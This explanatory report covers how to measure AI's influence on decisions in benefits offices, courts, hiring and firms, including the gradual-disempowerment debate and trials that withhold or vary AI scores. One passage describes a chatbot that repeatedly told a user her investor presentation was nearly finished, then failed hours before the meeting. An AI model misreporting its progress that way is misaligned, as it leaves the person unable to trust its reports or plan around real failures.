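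Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots daily. Participants recorded examples of their AI use and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. Google funded the research, which took place between April and July 2025.

Many participants felt AI made them better able to shape their own lives. They described finishing tasks faster, thinking more clearly, managing their emotions and communicating better. One parent, called Koh in the study, used AI to learn enough about autism to question the clinicians treating their son.

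Participants reported fewer gains in their ability to navigate and shape institutions, and they generally did not feel that AI gave them more influence over the labour market, government or technology. A German participant described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. People could therefore feel more capable in their own lives but no more powerful, or even less powerful, as citizens.

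They also still felt in control after serious failures. A business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains people perceive may be illusory, or may come with a loss of abilities they will need later.

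People's sense of control is still evidence of how much control they have, because they often know what they want and notice when they don't get it, as those who regretted sending messages written by Claude did. But they cannot easily tell what they would have achieved without AI, and someone who has adopted a false belief may feel better informed than before. People also tend to judge AI by the parts of their lives they can observe. For example, a benefits claimant may be delighted with the chatbot that helps him fill in a form and not know that the benefits officer no longer reads it.

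### Individual gains and collective losses

*human empowerment in an ai society*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes an individual's loss of agency from people imposing their will on others and from humanity losing the ability to steer its future. One can decrease while another increases. For example, AI might help someone run her own life while her employer uses it to control more of her working day.

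Even when everyone correctly says that AI helps them, they may not gain anything as a group. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for ten jobs, so each has a 10% chance. If only one of them uses AI to improve her application, her chance might rise to 20%. If everyone uses it, each applicant's chance returns to 10%. Anyone who then stopped might fall to 5%, so each applicant would be right to say that AI doubled her chances, and none of them could easily stop.

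One person's assistant can also reduce somebody else's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for colleagues to organise their own work. The manager is happy with the result, and this can happen even if the assistant has no information about the colleagues.

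Yang and colleagues tested this idea in simulated grids, where an assistant moved boxes to help a user reach goals while a bystander pursued goals of their own. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened next, and compared the trained assistant with a reference assistant. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the assistant's abilities and what it was trained to do. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The simulated bystanders did not learn to respond strategically, so these percentages do not apply to offices, where colleagues can complain.

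Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that the same problem could arise across society even if everyone had a loyal AI assistant. Corporations and states would also have AI systems, probably more powerful ones, and could coordinate them more easily than millions of individuals with different goals could coordinate theirs.

Kulveit's illustration starts with individuals holding 60% of the agency in the world, and corporations and states 20% each. Suppose AI then doubles what individuals can do but makes corporations and states five times as capable. If influence is proportional to capability, individuals' share falls to 37.5% (120 out of 320), although they can do twice as much as before. These numbers are invented, and real influence also depends on laws and alliances. Kulveit thinks personal AI would help somewhat, but that people would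 also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

### Power passing to other people

When individuals lose influence, it may go to other people rather than to AI, as it did when profiling in Poland shifted authority from clerks to ministry officials. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, worries that people will increasingly delegate decisions to AI tools owned by the same two companies, and will become worse at thinking critically while the companies gain influence.

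This is one person's concern, not a finding of the study. However, the market for AI is already concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs in 2025.

Concentration also affects whether people could do without a particular system. A single wholesaler can probably move from Claude to a rival within a few weeks. If a failure forced thousands of firms to move at once, the rivals might not have enough capacity. Each firm could therefore be free to leave on its own even if they could not all leave together. Such a failure would not necessarily make anyone else more powerful, either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that several parties can lose control at the same time.

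### How delegation could extend human control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes responding to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, challenges the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI that reliably served their interests could handle complex problems better. People would make fewer decisions themselves but might get more of what they want, so they would have more effective control. On this view, refusing to hand decisions to such AI could be a grave mistake.

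The notes also argue that humans could keep economic power even if AI did all the work. People who owned capital could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. This would probably leave most of the power with a small number of people rather than with AI. The notes put the chance that all humans lose power, despite well-aligned AI, at roughly a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They make clear that this is a guess, but it affects what one should measure. A fall in most people's influence could mean that a few people are gaining power, and a measure that lumped all humans together would miss it.

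Making a decision personally is different from controlling it. A company owner who hires a good manager usually gains control over the company's results, even though she makes fewer decisions. She keeps that control because she can read the accounts, ask another expert and dismiss the manager. If people hand over decisions to AI and can no longer do anything similar, their control depends on the AI continuing to serve them well, and the case for delegation is only as strong as the evidence that it will.

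Voluntary use can also help people challenge those who decide for them. Suppose the benefits office refuses 10,000 claims, and 500 claimants appeal. If AI helps claimants understand the refusal letters, 3,000 might appeal instead, and the tribunal might find faults in the recommendations the officer signed. Thousands of additional conversations would then have given people more control over the benefits office.

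## Records and surveys of who decides

When a benefits office refuses a claim, it normally keeps a file with a date, an amount and a signature. A few more entries could show whether the officer who signed the file also made the decision. The office could record them during its ordinary work, without running an experiment.

### A model record for one decision

Suppose a former warehouse worker with a back injury claims a disability benefit of $900 a month. The office's AI system recommends an outcome, and a benefits officer decides. A useful record of his claim would have seven entries:

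| Entry | This claim | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| What was at stake | $900 a month for two years, or $21,600 | A weight for the decision |
| Who was entitled to decide | The officer, who may grant up to $1,000 a month alone | Formal authority |
| The AI's output | Refuse, because the claimant missed a medical examination | One half of the disagreement rate |
| The officer's judgement before seeing it | Grant $900 a month | The other half |
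| The outcome | Refused | Whether she relied on the AI |
| Reason for any departure | "Missed examination" | Why she changed her mind |
| Later reversals | A tribunal granted the claim five months later, because the office had sent the appointment letter to an old address | Whether the decision held up |

The officer first disagreed with the AI and then followed it, so the AI changed the decision. An override log would not record this, because she did not override the AI. The office should therefore ask officers for a reason when they change their own first judgement, as well as when they override the AI.

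If the office kept this record for a random 1,000 of its claims, it could calculate the rates that usage counts leave out. Suppose officers' first judgements differed from the AI's output on 120 claims, and they followed the AI on 90 of those. The disagreement rate would be 12%, the reliance rate 75%, and the AI would have changed 9% of the decisions. With only 120 disagreements, the true reliance rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 83%, so a rise to 80% the next year would be weak evidence of a real change.

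The officer's first judgement is the most valuable entry and takes the most time to collect. If reading a file takes two hours, 1,000 first judgements would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one officer's time. The entry can also be unreliable, because a busy officer might look at the recommendation first and copy it. Recording the time of each entry would help to catch this, but it would not help if she had formed her view from an AI-written summary of the file, because her judgement would then already reflect the AI's choice of facts.

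The other entries have weaknesses too. The second row gives the officer's formal authority but not whether her manager would tolerate her using it. A convincing written reason may not be the officer's own, since an AI system can write one for her in seconds. Reversals mostly follow appeals, so an office whose claimants rarely appeal will look more reliable than it is. Officers may also change their behaviour if managers use the records to judge them, as the Polish clerks did when they avoided changing profiles.

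### When a credit score is the decision

Lawmakers and courts have had to determine when an AI output counts as a decision, because people's rights can depend on it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented.

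The word "solely" leaves room for the rubber-stamping that Green warned about. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency described its method only in general terms and said that its clients made the lending decisions.

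The court held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision by producing a score if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the court relied on a factual description from the German court that referred the case, which said that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

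The court warned, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that firms could circumvent Article 22 if SCHUFA's score counted only as "a preparatory act" and the bank's refusal as the only decision. The applicant could then lose her right to meaningful information about the logic behind the score. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024), by the law firm Bristows, notes that the ruling extends Article 22 to companies that only supply scores. It also treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they never invoke it.

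In the ruling, the court considered what lenders do with the score, which is a big improvement on asking whether a human took part. But a high refusal rate after low scores does not show how many decisions the scores changed. Suppose lenders refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If loan officers would have refused 95 of those 97 without the score, it changed two decisions. If they would have refused only 50, it changed 47. The applicants may need an explanation in both cases, so the difference probably matters less to a privacy court than to someone measuring decision authority.

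It is also unclear how much a bank must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it, a question raised in an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. Even a bank that refuses everyone below a certain score keeps some control, because it chooses the cut-off.

### The American test of a "principal basis"

The US government applies a different test to its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, set it out in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services.

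A system can meet this definition even with a human in the loop. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, although an agency can document why a particular system does not meet the definition. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their effects, train the staff who operate them and give people a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements.

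The most detailed account of how to apply the test is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), by the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. It describes the inquiry as "functional, not formal". If officials in practice approve the AI's output without reviewing the underlying record, the output is a principal basis for the decision, even if the written procedure requires a review. If an official independently reviews the evidence and bases her decision on it, the output generally is not a principal basis.

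Kupor wants the file for a recommendation to reject or select an applicant to contain the official's own conclusion and a rationale that cites specific application material. An official who only restates the AI's rationale for an adverse recommendation, without checking it against the application, has let the AI supply the justification. The benefits officer who wrote "missed examination" without looking for the appointment letter would fail this standard. The guidance covers only hiring, though, and Kupor presents it as his agency's view rather than an official OMB ruling.

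Kupor's test checks what justified a decision, which can differ from what caused it. When two applicants are both excellent, an official could write a well-sourced case for either. If she writes it for the one the AI ranked first, the file will pass even if she would have chosen the other without the ranking. But if she copies the AI's reasons, the file will fail even if she would have picked the same person anyway. The test is therefore better at detecting rubber-stamping than persuasion.

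Some experts think "principal basis" is the wrong threshold. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026), Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calls it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argues that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be easier to apply, but it would treat a system that checks an applicant's spelling the same as one that ranks all the applicants, so as a measure of authority it would have the same problem as a usage count.

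### The federal inventory

American agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The combined inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses. Agencies classed 445 of them (about 12%) as high-impact. Government Executive (2026) reports that 215 of the high-impact uses were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, including software that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres.

Estimates of growth in federal AI use depend on the 2024 figure they start from. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase since 2024 at 69%. Government Executive starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, which would make the increase 106%. This lower figure may come from an early version of the 2024 inventory that some agencies had not yet completed.

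Much of the growth may come from better reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump came from a change in reporting, not a major change in how much AI the agency used. According to Brookings' figures, those 407 additional entries make up more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. Many of the listed systems are also not in full operation. Among uses for which agencies gave a stage, nearly 60% were pilots or still in development, and FedScoop found that about 9% of all entries had been retired.

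The inventory also omits the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic and applied research. Brookings notes that it leaves out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office set up in 2025. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, so a points system like Poland's might not appear in the inventory.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including writing first drafts and summarising long reports. An agency can report such a use once even if many offices have it. This saves staff a lot of paperwork, and most of these uses are probably harmless. But if a benefits officer decides claims from summaries, the summarising may matter more than anything else the agency's AI does. OMB still requires agencies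 to list a common use separately if they judge it high-impact.

The form has no field for how many decisions a system affects, who has the final say on them or how often staff depart from its output, which is its biggest omission for people interested in decision authority. It does cover the system's outputs and, for high-impact systems in full use, whether operators get enough training, whether there is a fail-safe and whether people can appeal. The answers would show which of these high-impact systems have some safeguards, but Brookings found that more than 85% of their entries lacked some of the required risk information.

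Agencies decide for themselves which of their systems are high-impact. FedScoop reports that they listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined that these were not. Brookings also matched entries across the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including software for triaging threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of those cases, the agency justified the change by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of these judgements may be correct, but an outsider would need something like the model record to check them.

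The inventory still helps auditors decide where to look. An auditor sampling decisions at Veterans Affairs could start with the department's 215 high-impact systems instead of sending a questionnaire to every office.

### Local Law 144 and employers' own judgement

Private employers in New York City decide whether their own software is covered by Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. The law applies to automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

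Under the city's narrow definition of the key phrase, a tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that gives an AI score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each, is covered, but would no longer be if it cut the AI score to 30% and raised the other two to 35% each.

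However, a score's weight is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose interviewers and test markers give every applicant a 7 or an 8 out of ten, while the AI's scores run from 1 to 10. With a weight of 30%, the AI's score can move an applicant's total by 2.7 points, while the interview and test together can move it by only 0.7. Whenever two applicants' AI scores differ by at least three points, the one with the higher AI score will rank higher, whatever their interview and test scores. The employer would still have no obligations to candidates under this part of the rule.

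For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of the law's first months, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may have been breaking the law, may not have used any such tool, or may have concluded that their tool did not substantially assist anyone. Outsiders could not tell which, and Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this.

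The study covered only the law's early period, so employers could have improved later. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, suggests that enforcement remained weak. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had also received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years, possibly because candidates who never received a notice had no reason to think that software had assessed them.

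A low count of published audits is therefore not evidence that few employers let software influence their hiring. A regulator could learn more by requiring every large employer to declare which tools it uses and why it thinks each one falls outside the law. Employers could still make false declarations, but the lack of a published audit would no longer be ambiguous.

### Surveys of who may hire, spend or set prices

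Economists were studying who makes decisions in firms long before modern AI. Bloom and colleagues linked information technology with plant managers' autonomy using interviews from the World Management Survey, which has covered firms in dozens of countries since the early 2000s. Its questions address authority directly, so the answers come much closer to measuring it than an adoption rate does.

The U.S. Census Bureau asks similar questions on a larger scale in its *Management and Organizational Practices Survey*, which went to tens of thousands of manufacturing plants for 2010, 2015 and 2021. Plants that belong to larger firms report whether the plant, headquarters or both decide on hiring permanent staff, large pay rises, new products, prices and advertising. They also report the largest purchase the plant can make without asking headquarters. The 2015 and 2021 rounds also covered the use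 of data and predictive analytics.

Linking these answers to data on the same plants' use of AI would show whether decision authority shifts when plants adopt AI. Suppose 60% of plants set their own prices in one round of the survey. By the next round, the share has fallen to 45% among plants that adopted AI in between, and to 57% among those that did not. The 12-point gap would suggest that AI adoption was associated with a shift of pricing decisions to headquarters. It would not prove that AI caused the shift, because a new chief executive who prefers central control might also be more inclined to buy AI.

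Such a link would take little work, since the Bureau already identifies the businesses in its surveys. The main obstacle is that the Bureau measures AI adoption every two weeks but decision rights only about every five years, and a good deal can change in between. Adding a few questions about decision rights to the fortnightly survey, perhaps once a year, would help.

A deeper limitation of the surveys is that every possible answer about who decides is a person or an office. If software sets a plant's prices and the manager approves them in bulk each Monday, she would truthfully answer that the plant decides. Linked data of this kind could therefore show authority moving from the plant to headquarters but not from the plant to software. The Bureau could add an answer for prices that take effect without anyone approving them individually. It could also ask what happened the last time a manager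 disagreed with the software's price. Managers would sometimes misremember, but their answers would give a rough reliance rate for thousands of plants.

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. About 90% of the American managers said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

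These percentages are adoption rates, and they cover tools as simple as software that records working hours. The survey's questions about trust are more relevant to authority. Many managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter of those whose firms used them worried that it was unclear who would be accountable if a tool led to a wrong decision. If managers are unsure who is accountable for a decision, they are probably also unsure who controls it. The survey recorded only managers' views, and workers who receive a schedule or performance rating from the software might give a different account of whether their manager can change it.

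### The AI Power Disparity Index

Surveys of firms cannot show whether AI companies are gaining power over universities, governments or the public. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 paper by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a composite measure that would track this, but nobody has yet collected the data for it.

The proposal starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It follows the political scientist Robert Dahl in treating power as a relationship, in which one actor's wishes affect what another does. For each pair of groups, in each direction, the index would describe six things:

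- the bases of the first group's power, such as money, data or computing capacity
- the means by which it uses them, such as passing a law or funding research
- the scope, or which aspects of the other group's behaviour it can affect
- the degree, or how much it changes the probability of each action
- the cost to the first group of exerting influence
- the cost to the other group of complying.

Four groups have 12 such relationships, so even the simplest version would need 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the indicators with a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of everyone's views after each round. Anonymity matters because an activist might hesitate to contradict an executive whose company funds her field.

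Of the six dimensions, degree is the most useful for studying decision authority, because it requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose an AI company offers a ministry free software with a built-in rule for ranking benefit claims. If this raises the chance that the ministry adopts the rule from 10% to 60%, the company's degree of power over that choice is 50 percentage points. Counting the ministry's software licences would not reveal this. But somebody would have to estimate the original 10% chance, and the experts in a Delphi panel might disagree about it for good reasons.

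Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators would be imperfect. They note that counting an actor's press releases to measure its means of shaping the political agenda would not fully capture its ability to decide what the media emphasise. Different kinds of power, such as having a great deal of money and being able to pass laws, may also be impossible to add together sensibly. The index would therefore publish a profile of each group and each relationship, with a written report, as well as simpler summaries.

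The index defines power as a relation among human actors, so it would not directly measure gradual disempowerment. If ministries and AI companies both came to follow whatever their AI systems recommended, the index would have no entry for those systems. The index could still detect a shift of power from the public to the companies that build AI, which is an important part of what worries people.

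### What counts as one decision

The choice of what to count as one decision can determine the measured share of decisions made by AI, a single figure that people worried about disempowerment would like to have. Somebody would have to make that choice even with a perfect record of every case.

Suppose that in one year a benefits office's AI system settles 9,000 claims for travel expenses, averaging $40 each, with no human involved. Officers decide 1,000 disability claims, averaging $10,000 each, without using AI. Each disability claim raises four questions: whether the person qualifies, at what rate, from what date and when the office should review the case. The AI system also scans 50,000 existing claims for fraud and flags none.

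| What the office counts | Settled by AI | Decided by officers | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Questions settled | 9,000 | 4,000 | 69% |
| Claims, plus existing claims that the AI left alone | 59,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| Money at stake | $360,000 | $10 million | 3.5% |

All four shares are correct, so an office could report 90% to seem modern or 3.5% to reassure the public.

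The 50,000 claims that the AI did not flag are especially hard to classify. People would not normally call an unflagged claim a decision, and counting each one as a decision makes the AI look very powerful when it took no action. But if the system should have flagged 500 of them, missing them cost the office money. OMB's memorandum says that AI can create risks even when it is not apparent that a decision took place, for example when a system "silently declines to take an action".

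Federal agencies face the same difficulty with their inventories. OMB defines a use case as a "specific scenario" in which AI serves an agency's mission, which agencies can interpret broadly or narrowly. One agency could list a claims system as a single use, while another with a similar system could list its summaries, fraud checks and letters as three uses and appear to use three times as much AI.

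Weighting decisions by the money involved avoids some absurd results but produces others. A $40 travel claim may determine whether a poor claimant can get to a hospital, while a company might barely notice a $10,000 grant. An office could instead weight decisions by how many people they affect or how hard they are to reverse. Each choice depends on a judgment about what matters, which the office should state.

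Rules are even harder to include in the total. Counting a new limit on back payments once gives it almost no weight among 10,000 other decisions, but counting it once for each claim it affects would include some of the money twice, because the officers' decisions on the same claims are also counted. It is probably better to count rules separately and record who proposed each one, who approved it and how many cases it governs.

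A partial remedy is to test how sensitive a composite index is to its makers' choices, as recommended in the handbook that Kim and colleagues follow, from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. An office could calculate AI's share with several units and weights and publish all the results. If every version rose from one year to the next, the choice of unit would hardly affect the conclusion that the AI was settling more. If the share rose when measured by number of claims but fell when measured by money, the office would have to look at which claims had moved.

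A question about one kind of decision is often more useful than a single share across all decisions. The office could ask who decides disability claims above $5,000 a year, count each claim once, and keep the model record for a random sample. The result would not cover travel expenses, but people could agree on it even if they disagreed about how to weight a travel claim against a disability claim.

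## Tests of who decides

A benefits office with good records can work out how often its officers deferred to the AI. The records don't show whether officers would notice a serious error, or whether the office could still decide claims if the AI stopped working. To find out, somebody has to run an experiment.

### Withholding the AI's output

The office could hide the AI's recommendation on a random half of its claims. Because the split would be random, any large difference between decisions on the two halves would probably be due to the recommendation.

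Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial like this with researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. At a defendant's first hearing, a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond" (release on a signed promise to return).

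*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff printed the score for the hearing only if the number was even. Only the clerk knew which numbers were coming, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

The first analysis covered 1,891 cases. Commissioners gave signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the score and also in 705 of the 948 cases with it. Imai and colleagues concluded that the score had little overall effect on decisions.

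The average effect can be near zero even when the AI changes many decisions. Suppose the benefits office approves 600 of 1,000 claims without the AI's recommendation and 600 of another 1,000 with it. The AI may have changed nothing, or it may have turned 50 refusals into approvals and 50 approvals into refusals, changing 10% of the decisions made with its recommendation.

Something similar happened in Dane County. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with what the score recommended, including in the cases where the commissioner never saw it. The percentages below follow from their counts:

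| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The score made commissioners harsher towards some defendants and more lenient towards others, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. To detect this, researchers need the AI's output for every case, including those where nobody sees it.

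These figures also give rough values for the disagreement and reliance rates. Without the score, commissioners' decisions differed from its recommendation in about 30% of cases. With it, their decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often. If the score never moved a decision away from its recommendation, it changed 5.6% of decisions, and the reliance rate was about 19% (5.6 out of 30). If it sometimes did, it changed more than 5.6%. Chance variation in the 5.6 points alone means the reliance rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 32%.

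If a points formula counts as AI, every case in the second group would have counted as AI use, but commissioners kept most of their authority over these decisions. The lawyers at the hearing could also see the score, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which also show modest changes towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But among all defendants, 28% were involved in new criminal activity before their cases ended when the score was available, and 27% when it was not. Missed court dates and days in jail also did not differ significantly.

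Someone looking only at crime or jail figures would have concluded that the score had no effect. Griffin and colleagues think the score probably predicted risk poorly. They also estimate that a different bail decision would have changed the behavior of only about 5% of defendants.

Trials also depend on an institution's willingness to keep running them. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The summary of the final results came out four years later. By then, the county had long been without a comparison group, so it could not have used the same method to check whether commissioners were relying on the score more.

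Researchers have since run another randomised trial of the same score in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) notes that they could see all the information judges had when they made each decision. This should make it easier to tell whether a judge followed the score or reached the same conclusion from the file.

### Showing a different score

Some institutions won't withhold a tool they already rely on. They could vary what it recommends instead, but deliberately showing reviewers a worse score for some people would harm those people. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem at a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications.

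For 73% of applicants, the models gave scores that fell in different tenths of the ranking. Among these applicants, showing the more favourable score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions barely depended on which score they saw.

That result suggests that the officers kept their authority, but the evidence is limited. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the margin of error allows for an increase of up to 1.1 percentage points. The more favorable score could therefore have raised an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment also could not show what the officers would have done without a score. The university introduced the scores partly to help officers decide which applications to read early, and either model could have influenced that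 choice.

### Whether the decisions got better

Evidence that AI changed decisions does not show that it improved them. Improvement is hard to check in bail cases because nobody can observe how a defendant held on bail would have behaved if released on a signature bond.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues get round part of this problem by counting a decision as wrong if the commissioner releases someone who then misbehaves, or sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Only the first kind of error is visible, but random assignment means that the cases decided with and without the score should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If commissioners release fewer of those people when they have the score, they must be setting unnecessary bail for more of them.

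Without the score, 23.1% of defendants received a signature bond and then missed court, and 51.6% received one and appeared. With the score, the shares were 23.3% and 51.1%. The share released on a signature bond who then missed court therefore rose by 0.2 percentage points, and unnecessary bail rose by about 0.6 points (before rounding). Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy.

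The researchers also compared commissioners with a system in which the score decides alone, although no court tried one. When the score recommended release but the commissioner set bail, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved without it. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for the score in those cases. Even with this uncertainty, the score alone would have set unnecessary bail more often than the commissioners did. So would Llama 3, an older language model given the same facts.

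This comparison could help a county decide who should have authority over bail, but it does not show who has it now. Commissioners who copied every recommendation from an excellent score would make accurate decisions and have a reliance rate of 100%.

### Recording the human judgement first

Withholding the AI's output shows only the net change across a group of decisions. To identify which individual decisions changed, the office needs to record each officer's judgement before she sees the output, as in the model record. It can then calculate the disagreement and reliance rates directly.

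A count of changed answers does not give the reliance rate, which is the share of disagreements in which people give way to the advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. They could have given way in 70% of their disagreements, if they disagreed with the advice in 10% of cases, or in only 10%, if they disagreed in 70% of cases.

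The main drawback is losing the time that AI would have saved. If an officer can decide a claim in 30 minutes from an AI-written summary but needs two hours to read the file, each first judgement made from the file takes an extra 90 minutes.

Asking for a judgement first also changes how people behave. An officer who has just read a whole file knows more than usual, and she may be more inclined to defend an answer she has put in writing. Both effects would make her rely on the AI less than she normally does. Some officers may have no view of a claim, and the form should let them say so, because otherwise the office will record their guesses as disagreements with the AI.

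The office can measure this distortion by combining the two tests. Suppose it randomly divides 3,000 claims into three equal groups:

| What officers do | Final decisions that match the AI's output |
|---|---|
| Decide without seeing the AI's output | 700 of 1,000 |
| See the AI's output from the start | 880 of 1,000 |
| Write down a judgement, then see the AI's output | 790 of 1,000 |

Officers working alone differ from the AI on 300 of every 1,000 claims. When they see its output from the start, they match it on 180 more claims. If nobody moves away from the AI's answer, the reliance rate is 180 out of 300, or 60%. The rate is only 30% when officers write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. An office that only tested officers this second way would underestimate ordinary reliance by half.

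If the office wants officers to rely less on the AI, the distortion may be a good reason to make the test permanent. The office could then require a first judgement for the largest claims, where it is worth spending 90 minutes, and let officers handle the others as usual.

### Planting errors

Neither of these tests shows whether people would catch a bad mistake, because real mistakes may be rare and nobody may know which outputs were wrong. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes detecting rubber-stamping by sending overseers examples they should flag and checking whether they do.

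Suppose the office plants 50 wrong recommendations among several thousand real ones, and officers catch ten. The catch rate is 20%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%. The office can be fairly sure that officers miss most errors of this kind. But if they catch 15 of 50 the next year, it can't tell whether training has helped. With 200 planted errors and 40 caught, the interval would narrow to about 15% to 26%.

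The result depends heavily on which errors the office plants. Almost anyone would notice a claimant aged 190, but nobody could notice a false income figure that matched every document in the file. A fair test would use errors that a careful officer could find in the file, preferably copied from real mistakes found on appeal. Planting too many would make officers unusually alert. The office should also count how often officers reject correct recommendations, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

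A reader of the post objected that this method focuses on failures that are easy to anticipate and test for, and overlooks institutional incentives that can make oversight fail. Even when people spot a problem, they may not act because they fear legal liability, or the institution may respond too slowly.

An officer who flags 45 of 50 planted errors may still let a real one pass if correcting it would mean admitting that the office had wrongly refused hundreds of earlier claims. The office could test part of its response to real errors by tracking how long managers take to act on each flag. If officers report a fault within an hour but managers take six weeks to suspend the software, inattention didn't cause the delay. Fear of liability is much harder to test, because a mistake in a fictional file exposes nobody to a lawsuit.

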